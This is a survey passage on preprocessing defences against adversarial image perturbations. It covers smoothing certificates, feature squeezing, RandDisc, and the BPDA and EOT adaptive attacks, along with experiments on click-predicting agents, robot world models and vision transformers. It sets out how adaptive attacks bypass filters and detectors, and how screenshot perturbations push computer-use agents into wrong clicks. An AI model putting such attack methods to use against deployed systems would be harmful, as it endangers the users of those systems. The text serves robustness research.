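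This scheme is closely related to adding uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, which has the same Lipschitz constant. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, many noisy values fall in a middle range that any original value could have produced, so they carry no information. When the thresholds are independent, the random splits have the same effect, apart from a change of scale, as adding the noise and then replacing every value in that range with 0.5. The classifier only has to learn to ignore one value instead of a wide range.

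The bound on the sum holds even if the thresholds depend on each other, and this makes a deterministic version possible. Levine and Feizi draw a fixed list of offsets $v_i$ once, when they train the classifier, and set every threshold from a single random number:

$$t_i = (t_{\text{base}} + v_i) \bmod 2\lambda.$$

Image files have only 256 levels, so it is enough to consider thresholds halfway between levels. That leaves $2\lambda \times 255$ possibilities for $t_{\text{base}}$. The defender runs the classifier once for each and computes the vote shares without sampling error. At the highest noise level tested, $\lambda$ is about 6.06, which requires about 3,090 runs. Independent thresholds would require about $3{,}090^d$ runs.

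The offsets give different values different thresholds, so each run at this noise level preserves some information about roughly 8% of the values. If every value had the same threshold, the classifier would receive a uniformly grey image in 92% of runs.

Uniform noise cannot be simplified in the same way. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample in which an attacker changes two values from $(0.8, 0.2)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$. The classifier returns 1 if the first value exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same noise to both values does not change their difference, so the vote share for 1 drops from 100% to 0%. For $\lambda = 0.5$ and an $\ell_1$ change of 0.4, the guarantee would limit the drop to 40 points.

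On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 72.25% of images at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5, compared with 71.09% for their best run with uniform noise. At a radius of 4, the figures were 36.46% and 27.12%. The gain came mostly from exact counting at medium noise levels and mostly from the single grey value at high levels. Computing a certificate took 0.41 seconds at the highest noise level, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with 100,000 samples.

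The guarantee is deterministic only if the attacked image also uses the 256 levels, so an attacker who can submit values between them falls outside the exact guarantee. Like the earlier $\ell_1$ certificate, the method does little against small changes to every value. No certified radius can exceed $\lambda$, and even a radius of 6.06, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is only about half a level per value.

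## Experiments with attackers who do not know about the preprocessing

For photographs, the certificates cover only changes too small for an image file to record, so the case for preprocessing at ordinary perturbation budgets depends on experiments with actual attacks. In the simplest experiments, the attacker does not know about the preprocessing. Researchers build perturbations against the classifier alone, pass the altered images through the preprocessing and count how many the classifier then labels correctly.

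### Why the design favours the defence

Attackers often look for the smallest change that causes an error, so they stop just past the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is 0.20 away from an image and the attacker stops at 0.21. Preprocessing that removes a tenth of the perturbation pulls the image back to 0.19, where the classifier labels it correctly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per value returns the image to the correct side in 42% of draws, even if the boundary is flat. If the attacker had continued to 0.40, the preprocessing would have to remove more than half of the perturbation, and the noise would return the image to the correct side in only about three draws in 100,000.

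An attacker who does not know about the preprocessing has no reason to change an image further once it fools the only model they can test, because a larger change is easier to notice.

Some real attackers do not know about the preprocessing. They may reuse altered images that someone else made for a well-known network, or make new ones on a public network without knowing that a company filters the inputs to its own copy. A good result in a test with uninformed attackers is evidence that the defence protects against reused or transferred perturbations of the kind tested. Such a test does not show how well the defence works against an attacker who puts the same filter in front of their own copy and attacks the filter and network together.

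### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested several simple filters against eleven attacks, using 100 correctly classified images from each of three datasets. One filter rounds each colour value to a few evenly spaced levels. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window of neighbouring pixels, and non-local means averages similar patches across a larger area.

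Six of the eleven attacks are versions of a method by Carlini and Wagner (CW), which searches for the smallest change that produces a label of the attacker's choice. The versions differ in the norm that measures the change ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_0$, which is the number of changed pixels) and in how the attacker picks the label. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random starting point. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Its last column averages over all the attacks that Xu and colleagues ran on that dataset, including some not in the table.

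| Dataset and filter | No attack | FGSM | BIM | CW $\ell_\infty$ | CW $\ell_2$ | CW $\ell_0$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 99.43 | 54 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.00 |
| MNIST, 2 levels | 99.33 | 92 | 87 | 100 | 83 | 0 | 62.70 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 94.84 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 levels | 93.11 | 21 | 29 | 69 | 84 | 7 | 44.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 89.29 | 38 | 56 | 84 | 87 | 88 | 77.27 |
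| ImageNet, none | 69.70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ImageNet, 16 levels | 68.00 | 5 | 4 | 66 | 84 | 38 | 52.11 |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | 65.40 | 22 | 28 | 75 | 81 | 85 | 68.11 |

Rounding does little against CW $\ell_0$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because this attack changes a few pixels by a large amount and rounding preserves large changes. Median smoothing works much better because the altered pixels differ from their neighbours.

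On the colour images, the older and simpler attacks FGSM and BIM do more damage after filtering than CW $\ell_\infty$ and CW $\ell_2$. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make larger changes, which fits FGSM but not BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM's changes were smaller than those of CW $\ell_\infty$, both in $\ell_2$ distance (0.37 against 0.45) and in the largest change to a single value (2/255 against 3/255). Yet after rounding to 16 levels, accuracy was only 29% under BIM, compared with 69% under CW $\ell_\infty$. A likelier explanation is that BIM uses its whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, while CW $\ell_\infty$ keeps reducing the change as long as the model still gives the wrong label.

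The classifier's confidence in the wrong label poorly predicted whether the error would persist after rounding. The network misclassified the CW $\ell_2$ images for CIFAR-10 with an average confidence of 98%, yet rounding restored the correct label for 84% of them.

These accuracies are weak evidence of how well the defence would withstand an attack on the whole system. In Chen and colleagues' white-box test of rounding on CIFAR-10, changes about as large as BIM's here reduced accuracy to only 9.12%, although their network was different and their rounding coarser.

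Xu and colleagues also compared rounding with adversarial training on all 10,000 MNIST test images. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network with two-level rounding scored 93.03%, and a network trained on FGSM examples scored 92.38%. The comparison gives rounding an advantage, because the attacker knew the weights of the adversarially trained network but did not know about the rounding.

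They do not recommend any of the filters as a defence by itself. With two-level rounding, for example, an attacker can set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. The picture looks uniformly grey to a person, but rounding turns it into any black-and-white image the attacker wants.

### Detecting attacks by comparing predictions

Their actual proposal is a detector. It runs the classifier on the original input and on several filtered versions, and raises an alarm if the predictions differ too much. If $g(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels, and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are the filters, the score is

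$$s(x) = \max_j \|g(x) - g(q_j(x))\|_1.$$

The score ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when they are completely certain of different labels. The defender chooses a threshold that at most 5% of a sample of clean images exceed, which requires no examples of attacks. Xu and colleagues set the threshold on half of their images and measured the results on the other half. The detection rate includes only attacks that fooled the undefended classifier.

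| Dataset | Filters | Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 levels, median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 levels, median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 32 levels, median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The MNIST threshold can be very low because the filters hardly change the predictions for clean digits. On CIFAR-10, the filters change the predictions for clean images more, so the threshold has to be much higher. At that threshold, if only two labels are involved, a filter must move at least 57 percentage points of probability from one to the other to trigger detection, so it can change the label without the input being flagged.

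The average detection rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the successful examples from every version of CW, but only 55% from BIM and 21% from FGSM, the simplest attack.

False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 inputs are attacks. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the detector would catch about 85 of them and raise about 4,900 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, the detection rate fell to 61.88%. MagNet, a detector that filters images with a trained neural network, caught 50.46% at the same false-alarm rate. On MNIST, at a false-alarm rate of 0.40%, MagNet caught 95.61% of attacks and Xu and colleagues' detector caught 78.75%.

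According to *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018), existing attacks run at stronger settings can easily get past the combined detector with minimal visual distortion.

### Adding noise before squeezing

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, introduced randomised squeezing, which adds random noise before the filters. For every colour value, it draws a number uniformly between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, adds it, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. It then applies one of the filters and runs the classifier once. The noise is not used in training.

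Their "graybox" attacker knows the network completely but is unaware of the defence. They used the same networks and the same eleven attacks as Xu and colleagues, and repeated each test 200 times because the result changes with the noise. Each altered image counts as a single attempt, so the accuracies do not cover an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until the network misclassifies it.

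The best noise level was $\delta = 0.1$ for ImageNet and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. Noise of 0.05 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.6 in $\ell_2$ distance, roughly five times as far as the CW $\ell_2$ attack does. With rounding, larger values of $\delta$ sharply reduced accuracy because the noise pushed many values across the boundaries between levels. Median smoothing tolerated more noise because it evens out differences between neighbouring pixels.

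On ImageNet, noise followed by median smoothing gave 53.44% accuracy under FGSM and 70% under CW $\ell_2$. Xu and colleagues measured 22% to 33% under FGSM and 77% to 84% under CW $\ell_2$ with median smoothing alone, depending on the window size and target label. The noise therefore seems to have helped considerably against the larger FGSM changes and hurt somewhat against the smaller CW changes, most of which median smoothing could already remove.

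Sharad and colleagues also tested region-based classification, which takes a majority vote over 10,000 random points in a small cube around the input. It scored 79% under CW $\ell_2$ but 34.7% under FGSM. A vote rarely corrects an image that lies just across a flat boundary between classes. These results therefore suggest that many of the CW images lay in the small pockets of error that Szegedy and colleagues described, and that the FGSM images more often lay in wider regions.

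The same paper found that attackers with full knowledge defeat randomised squeezing, region-based classification and a third defence based on random cropping.

### RandDisc against the NIPS 2017 competition attacks

Testing against a fixed set of other people's attacks at least prevents a defender from choosing weak attack settings. Zhang and Liang downloaded the three top-ranked attacks from the 2017 competition for adversarial attacks and defences at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. They used them to alter the competition's 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. They ran RandDisc in front of a network already adversarially trained with FGSM. Since they expected these attacks to be weaker than an attack on the full system, they halved the noise to 16 levels and used ten cluster centres instead of five. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

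| Defence | First attack | Second attack | Third attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandDisc | 72.4 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 72.4 |
| Noise alone | 69.1 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 68.2 |
| Rounding to 4 levels (2-bit colour) | 61.2 | 61.3 | 69.9 | 64.0 |
| JPEG compression | 65.0 | 51.0 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| Competition winner | 87.3 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 55.1 |
| Competition runner-up | 57.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 49.8 |

The competition winner shows how much such results depend on the attack. Its designers had also submitted the first attack and trained their defence specifically to remove it. The defence's accuracy was 87.3% under that attack and 33.8% under the third. RandDisc's results varied much less between attacks.

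Adding clustering to noise raised mean accuracy by 4.2 points, with most of the gain coming from the third attack. On the other two attacks, RandDisc beat noise alone by about 3 points, which could partly be chance with 1,000 images. Noise alone did better than rounding alone on average, so most of RandDisc's advantage over rounding may come from the noise.

RandDisc also lowers accuracy on unattacked photographs, which accounts for 8.5 of the 24.7 points between the network's clean accuracy and RandDisc's mean accuracy under attack. Zhang and Liang give no results under these attacks for the adversarially trained network without preprocessing, so it is unclear how much of the 72.4% comes from RandDisc and how much from the network.

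### Screen-reading models

Newer tests with uninformed attackers, such as Belousov and colleagues' test of rounding in front of DINOv2, involve much larger models. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked models that take a screenshot and an instruction and return the coordinates of the place to click. Software agents use such models to operate a computer, so a wrong click could submit a form or buy something. The attacker changes each value in the screenshot by up to 16/255 to make the model either miss the right button or click a particular wrong one.

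Ran and Zhao then applied JPEG compression or a slight blur to the finished screenshots. JPEG compression is related to clustering because it rounds the strength of the fine and coarse patterns in each small block of the image. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two models, OS-Atlas and UGround, and what share of unattacked tasks each model got right.

| Model and preprocessing | Correct without attack | Click missed its target | Click hit the attacker's target |
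|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Some of the remaining misses are probably due to the preprocessing rather than the attack. The attack figures include only tasks that the model solved on the original screenshot. Compression alone makes OS-Atlas fail on at least 6% of those tasks, so it could explain up to about a third of the 19.61%. Forcing a click on a chosen button requires much more precise control of the output than causing a miss, which may be why preprocessing reduced those attacks further.

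Perturbations built for one model also worked to some extent on the other. Without preprocessing, MissClick made OS-Atlas miss on 38.56% of tasks when the attacker had built the perturbation for UGround, and an older attack on the model's internal image features did so on 54.72%. Ran and Zhao did not test compression or blur on these transferred perturbations. They also say their preprocessing results do not show robustness against an attacker who accounts for the compression or blur.

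## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the preprocessing

An attacker who knows about a filter can attack the filter and the classifier together, but must first overcome gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduces Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to handle rounding and uses an earlier method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), to handle randomness. Most later tests with adaptive attackers rely on these two methods.

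### A gradient for rounding

Take a picture with three grey pixels at 0.48, 0.52 and 0.10, and a defence that rounds each of them to 0 or 1. The classifier receives $z = (0, 1, 0)$ and computes the score

$$s(z) = 1 - 2z_1 + 1.5z_2 - z_3,$$

which is positive if it gives the right label. Here the score is 2.5. A very small change to any pixel leaves $z$ as it was, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero and PGD does not move at all.

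BPDA uses the real rounding to compute the score, but ignores it when computing the gradient. If $g$ is the preprocessing and $f$ the classifier, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

This treats the output of $g$ as if it changed by the same amount as its input. In the example, the gradient becomes $(-2, 1.5, -1)$, so the attacker raises the first and third pixels and lowers the second. After one step of size 0.015, the pixels are at 0.495, 0.505 and 0.115, and the score is still 2.5. After a second step, they are at 0.51, 0.49 and 0.13. The classifier now receives $(1, 0, 0)$, and the score falls to −1. Each pixel has moved by 0.03, just under 8/255.

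BPDA gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than PGD would without the rounding. The attacks in the paper used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

If the output of the preprocessing doesn't resemble its input, the attacker needs a different smooth stand-in, used only for the gradient. Against some defences, also using the stand-in for the score was many times less effective or did not work at all, because the attacker was then attacking an imitation of the defence. Running PGD on RandMix and reusing the images against RandDisc is this weaker kind of attack, because RandMix stands in for RandDisc in both the score and the gradient.

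### A gradient for noise

Random preprocessing has a usable gradient, but the gradient changes with every draw. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 1 on average and varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then has the right sign only 63% of the time. The average of 10 draws has the right sign 85% of the time, and the average of 100 almost always does.

EOT takes this average at every step of the attack. If $t$ is the random preprocessing, the method rests on the equation

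$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(t(x))].$$

The attacker wants the left side because they cannot predict the next draw and so have to lower the score on average. They can estimate the right side by sampling.

The equation fails when rounding follows the noise. For a pixel at 0.45, with cluster centres at 0 and 1 and noise with $\sigma = 0.15$, the average output rises about 2.5 times as fast as the pixel, because raising the pixel makes it more likely to round to 1. But within each draw the output is constant for small changes, so every sampled gradient is zero and so is their average. The attacker therefore has to use BPDA within each draw and then average. BPDA assumes a slope of 1, although the true slope is 2.5 for this pixel and only 0.08 for a pixel at 0.10. For a linear score, these errors don't change the direction of the step, because PGD uses only the sign of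 the gradient.

### Signs of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest an attack has failed for lack of a useful gradient:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one, which has probably become stuck.
- An attacker who sees only outputs, or who works on a different model, does better than one who knows the weights.
- Some accuracy remains when the budget is unlimited, although the attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else.
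- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points within the budget finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the attacker's success.

The retrained MNIST classifier that Feng and colleagues tested clearly showed the second sign, since Square Attack did far more damage than the gradient attack.

A defence can pass all five checks and still be weak, and the paper warns that the list may not cover every case. The checks are most useful for rejecting a claimed accuracy.

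### Claimed and re-measured accuracies

The same paper applied its attacks to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Their designers had claimed or argued, without proofs, that the defences were robust against white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, within the perturbation limits that the designers had chosen.

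The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of defences that alter or re-encode the input. A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 80 | 30 |
| Strongest of five input transformations | ImageNet | 0.01 (normalised $\ell_2$) | over 60 | 0 |
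| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 46 | 9 |

In thermometer encoding, the entry for a level is one if the colour value exceeds that level and zero otherwise. For level $k$ of $l$, the attackers used the stand-in

$$\min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big),$$

which rises steadily once $x$ has passed the level. (The paper says that rounding this down gives the original entry, but it has to be rounding up.) Without adversarial training, accuracy was already down to 1% at half the budget, 0.015.

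The designers' own results for the adversarially trained version were a sign that their white-box attack was weak, since it left accuracy at 80% while perturbations built on a different model reduced it to 67%. The re-measured accuracy of 30% is well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches without the encoding. Adding the encoding made the system worse because the network had learned to resist the designers' weak attack but not a stronger one.

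The five input transformations were cropping and rescaling, rounding to fewer colour levels, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and image quilting. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. Quilting replaces small patches of the image with patches from clean images, so it is similar to clustering with a codebook of patches. The attackers used EOT for cropping, BPDA for rounding and JPEG, and both together for the other two.

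They report that each transformation can be bypassed separately, but they report the 0% figure only for the strongest, so there is no separate figure for rounding. The budget is also unclear, because the text gives it as 0.01 on a normalised scale and as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per value, while the summary table gives 0.005.

Random resizing and padding enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size below 331 pixels and places it at a random position on a 331-pixel background. The designers had tried an attack on a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, but rejected a broader attack as "computationally impossible". EOT, which samples new patterns at every step, reduced accuracy to zero. The attackers aimed for a random wrong label for each image and counted the attack as a success only if the system made an error in all ten tries.

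PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby. Adding it to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

BPDA does not always reduce the accuracy of a rounding defence to zero. When Chen and colleagues used it to attack an ordinary MNIST classifier, the classifier kept most of its accuracy, because no choice of gradient can move a pixel across a rounding boundary that is farther away than the perturbation budget allows.

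### Detectors that compare predictions

The feature-squeezing detector of Xu and colleagues relies on disagreement between a model's predictions for an input and for its filtered versions, so the obvious adaptive attack is to make all of these predictions the same wrong label.

If the wrong label has probability at least $p$ both before and after filtering, the two lists of probabilities differ by at most $2(1-p)$ in $\ell_1$ distance. When $p$ is above one half, the wrong label is the top prediction both times and the detector's score stays below 1. This is under the CIFAR-10 alarm threshold of 1.1402, so the detector misses the attack. The MNIST threshold of 0.0029 is much stricter, but the attacker can still stay below it by raising $p$ to 99.86%.

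This explains why stronger settings of existing attacks were enough to get past the detector in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports a similar weakness in a detector that measures an input's distances to its neighbours. The detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know about it. The paper also cites 2017 work by He and colleagues for the view that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

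A detector can also add Gaussian noise to an input and check whether the label changes. If the boundary is flat and the attacked input lies a distance $t$ beyond it, a share $\Phi(t/\sigma)$ of the noisy copies keeps the wrong label. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the attacker must go 0.08 beyond the boundary for 95% of copies to keep the wrong label. For an image that started 0.20 from the boundary, the perturbation must grow from just over 0.20 to 0.28. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is well suited to finding such a perturbation because it optimises the average over noisy copies. The detector therefore forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation, but the increase is modest unless $\sigma$ is large relative to the image's distance from the boundary.

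### The same filters in front of newer systems

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested twelve preprocessing settings on a system with two classifiers. A small model on the user's device answers if its top label leads the runner-up by at least 0.72 in probability. Otherwise, the image goes to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker wants to reduce this lead so that the cloud receives unnecessary work and other users have to wait.

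The measure of success is offload, the share of images that the device sends to the cloud. Without an attack, offload was 46.3% on 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 raised offload to 99.9%, and a successful preprocessing defence would bring it back towards 46.3%.

The twelve settings were three strengths each of JPEG compression, rounding and Gaussian noise, plus a median filter, random resizing with padding, and rounding followed by the median filter. When the attacker ignored the preprocessing, the strongest JPEG compression did best, with offload at 85.6%. When the attacker took it into account, offload was at least 99.8% for every setting. Gu and colleagues used BPDA for the filters that used rounding or medians, and EOT with eight draws per step for the random ones. Repeating the adaptive attacks with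 two other random seeds changed the results by at most 0.2 points.

Preprocessing also made the system work less well for ordinary users. The strongest settings lowered the small model's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 points and raised clean offload by up to 7.5 points. The system therefore sent more clean images to the cloud, which the defence was meant to prevent.

These results are less decisive for strong noise than they look. The heaviest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 2/255, compared with 32/255 for RandDisc on photographs, and the coarsest rounding kept 32 levels per channel. The attacker's budget was also large. Without preprocessing, offload was nearly complete at 0.5/255, one sixteenth of the budget in the preprocessing tests, so a filter could have made the attack several times harder without changing the reported figures. The attacker also only had to reduce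 the model's confidence, which is easier than forcing a particular wrong label.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, found some remaining protection in a different kind of system. They attacked agents that control simulated robots from camera images. The agents use a world model, a learned simulation of how their surroundings will change. The researchers measured how much of the lost performance a filter restores:

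$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}},$$

where $R$ is the agent's score on the task. For example, if an attack reduces the score from 900 to 300 and a filter brings it back to 600, recovery is 0.5. If an attacker who allows for the filter holds the score at 400, recovery falls to 0.17.

JPEG compression and median filtering gave the highest recovery against uninformed attackers, but much of that recovery disappeared against adaptive ones. Gaussian noise lost less only because it had recovered little to begin with. In some cases its recovery was negative, meaning the agent did worse with the defence than without it.

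Filtering helped most when a simulated robot arm had to slide a plate, a task in which the large shapes remain visible after compression. It helped least when an agent had to balance a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because filters blur the thin pole, whose angle the agent needs to see.

The iterative attacks in this benchmark used ten steps, which is few for BPDA because its gradients are inexact. A longer attack might remove some of the remaining recovery.

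### The cost of an adaptive attack

Defenders sometimes answer that an adaptive attack is possible but takes a lot of resources. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *MOAT* for a defence of vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and process each patch as a token. Efficient versions discard unimportant tokens to save computation. The DeSparsify attack alters the image so that the network keeps more tokens.

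MOAT resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, applies a median filter and compresses the result as a JPEG. On one network, DeSparsify eliminated 60.6% of the savings without the defence and 7.5% with it. The defence reduced accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 76.5%. The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the preprocessing.

Goyal and colleagues argue that random resizing would force an adaptive attacker to use EOT, which takes much more computation, and that the rounding in JPEG compression would make the gradient unreliable. They did not run an experiment with adaptive attackers.

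The first reason is true, but the measured amount of computation is small. The adaptive attack of Gu and colleagues on random preprocessing took 40 steps with eight draws each, or 320 gradient computations per image, while the uninformed attack in the MOAT experiments took 500 steps. The networks and goals differ, so this comparison does not show that 320 computations would defeat MOAT, but an attacker who can run 500 steps can evidently run 320 gradient computations. The second reason is weaker still, since BPDA needs no extra computation per step and worked against JPEG compression in both the 2018 and the 2026 tests.

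*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects the argument in principle. If two defences fail at the same budget, one that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes a second. This is right when the attacker can prepare an image in advance. Computation time matters more when the attacker must respond in real time, for instance by altering each frame of a robot's camera feed before the controller acts on it. An attack that needs eight times as much computation might then be too slow.

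An attacker can sometimes do the computationally intensive part of an attack beforehand. In a test without preprocessing, Gu and colleagues computed one perturbation offline and added it to 2,000 new images, which raised offload from 45.85% to 78.75%.

### Filters trained to disagree

EOT works because different random draws tend to agree on which changes are harmful. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, try to remove this agreement. They place four small trained filters in front of an unchanged classifier and pick one at random for each input. Besides accuracy and resistance to attack, the training rewards filters for having different gradients. For two filters with gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, the measure of agreement is the squared cosine of the angle between them,

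$$\Gamma = \left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)^2.$$

It is 1 if the gradients lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles.

They first tested older defences on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, using BPDA and EOT together. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 0% on all four networks, although it had been between 19% and 41% under PGD from an uninformed attacker. With BaRT, which applies several random transformations such as blur, noise and colour shifts, accuracy was between 0% and 11%. These results agree with the earlier re-tests.

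Guesmi and Shafique report that DRIFT has 80% to 85% accuracy on clean images and 48% to 57% under EOT. They report 51% to 64% under BPDA and EOT together, which is a weaker attack because DRIFT's filters are smooth. The attacker already has exact gradients, and BPDA replaces them with approximate ones.

The main results used five draws per step, but accuracy drops considerably with more. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 57.6% with five draws to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. At 8/255 it fell from 37.5% to 18.5%. Accuracy was still falling at twenty draws, so even the lowest figures are probably too high.

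With only four filters, the attacker can compute the gradient through each one and take the exact average instead of sampling. This takes less work than five random draws, which miss at least one filter 77% of the time.

Disagreement between the filters' gradients also gives only limited protection. The theorem behind DRIFT concerns a perturbation built on a single filter, and such perturbations did transfer poorly in the experiments, but an EOT attacker builds one perturbation for all the filters. Suppose the four filters' gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other. A step along their average still raises the loss through each filter by half as much as a step of the same size aimed at that filter alone. To a first approximation, the attacker can therefore make up for the disagreement by doubling the perturbation budget.

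One comparison resembles the second sign of gradient masking. On ResNet-v2, an attack called VMI reduced DRIFT's accuracy to 53.4% without taking the filters into account. PGD with EOT did take them into account and should therefore have done clearly better, but it reduced accuracy only to 53.8%.

Guesmi and Shafique ran two checks to rule out gradient masking, following *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on adaptive attacks. In the first, they moved the image slightly in random directions and compared the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. They call the median difference in slope, between 0.005 and 0.008, small, but it is as large as the slopes the check is meant to confirm. The median gradient had length 1.67, and ViT-B/16 normally takes images with 150,528 values, so the predicted slope in a random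 direction is only about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528} = 0.004$.

For the second check, they plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth surface. The plot extends 3/255 along each of two unit vectors, so it covers points at most 0.017 away from the image in $\ell_2$ distance. An attack that changes every value by 4/255 moves the image by 6.1. A smooth surface over such a short distance is weak evidence about the region the attacker searches.

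The rewards for disagreement raised measured robustness. On ResNet-v2, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 3.7% without them and 53.8% with them. But filters that disagree make the gradient harder to estimate from five draws, so the improvement could come from a more robust system, a weaker attack or both. An attack that used the exact average over all four filters would help separate the two explanations.

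## Adaptive tests of noise combined with clustering, in images and speech

Zhang and Liang also tested RandDisc against a white-box attacker. They used the 1,000 competition photographs from ImageNet and an ordinary Inception-ResNet classifier, which labels 99.3% of them correctly without an attack. RandDisc added noise of 32 levels and used five cluster centres per image. The attacker ran ten steps of PGD on RandMix, the smooth version of the defence, averaging 100 gradients at each step, and then used the resulting images against RandDisc.

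### RandDisc on photographs

The table shows robust accuracy as a percentage. Zhang and Liang attacked rounding, JPEG compression and total variation smoothing through smooth approximations of their own.

| Defence | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Rounding to 4 levels | 20.4 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| JPEG compression | 22.4 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| Total variation smoothing | 25.5 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
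| Random resizing and padding | 30.7 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Noise alone | 57.3 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| RandMix | 60.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |
| RandDisc | 56.0 | 46.0 | 29.4 |

At the smallest budget, RandDisc does no better than noise alone. At 4/255, clustering adds 18 points. This may be because clustering absorbs much of the larger change in pixels whose values are far from a cluster border. Clustering may also make the attacker's gradient less reliable, which would raise measured accuracy without making the system more robust.

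Zhang and Liang varied the noise from 0 to 64 levels at a budget of 1/255. Accuracy was very low at zero noise, as expected from the earlier results on clustering photographs without noise. With the best noise level for each method, RandMix was 7.4 points more accurate than noise alone. Using more cluster centres raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

Zhang and Liang also replaced the centres computed from each image with eight fixed colours. RandMix's accuracy at the three budgets fell from 60.3%, 48.8% and 30.5% to 51.7%, 33.6% and 15.9%. They conclude that the codebook has to adapt to the image. But the test also raised the number of centres from five to eight, which by itself reduces robustness.

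Fixed centres may also make the attack easier. RandMix picks its centres at random from noisy pixels, and a change to the image can alter which pixels it picks. Ordinary gradients include the effect of changing a chosen pixel's value, but not the change in which pixels are likely to be chosen. Fixed colours don't depend on the image, so this problem doesn't arise. Measured accuracy is lower with a fixed codebook, but the defender can use the smoothing certificate, which gives a small guarantee.

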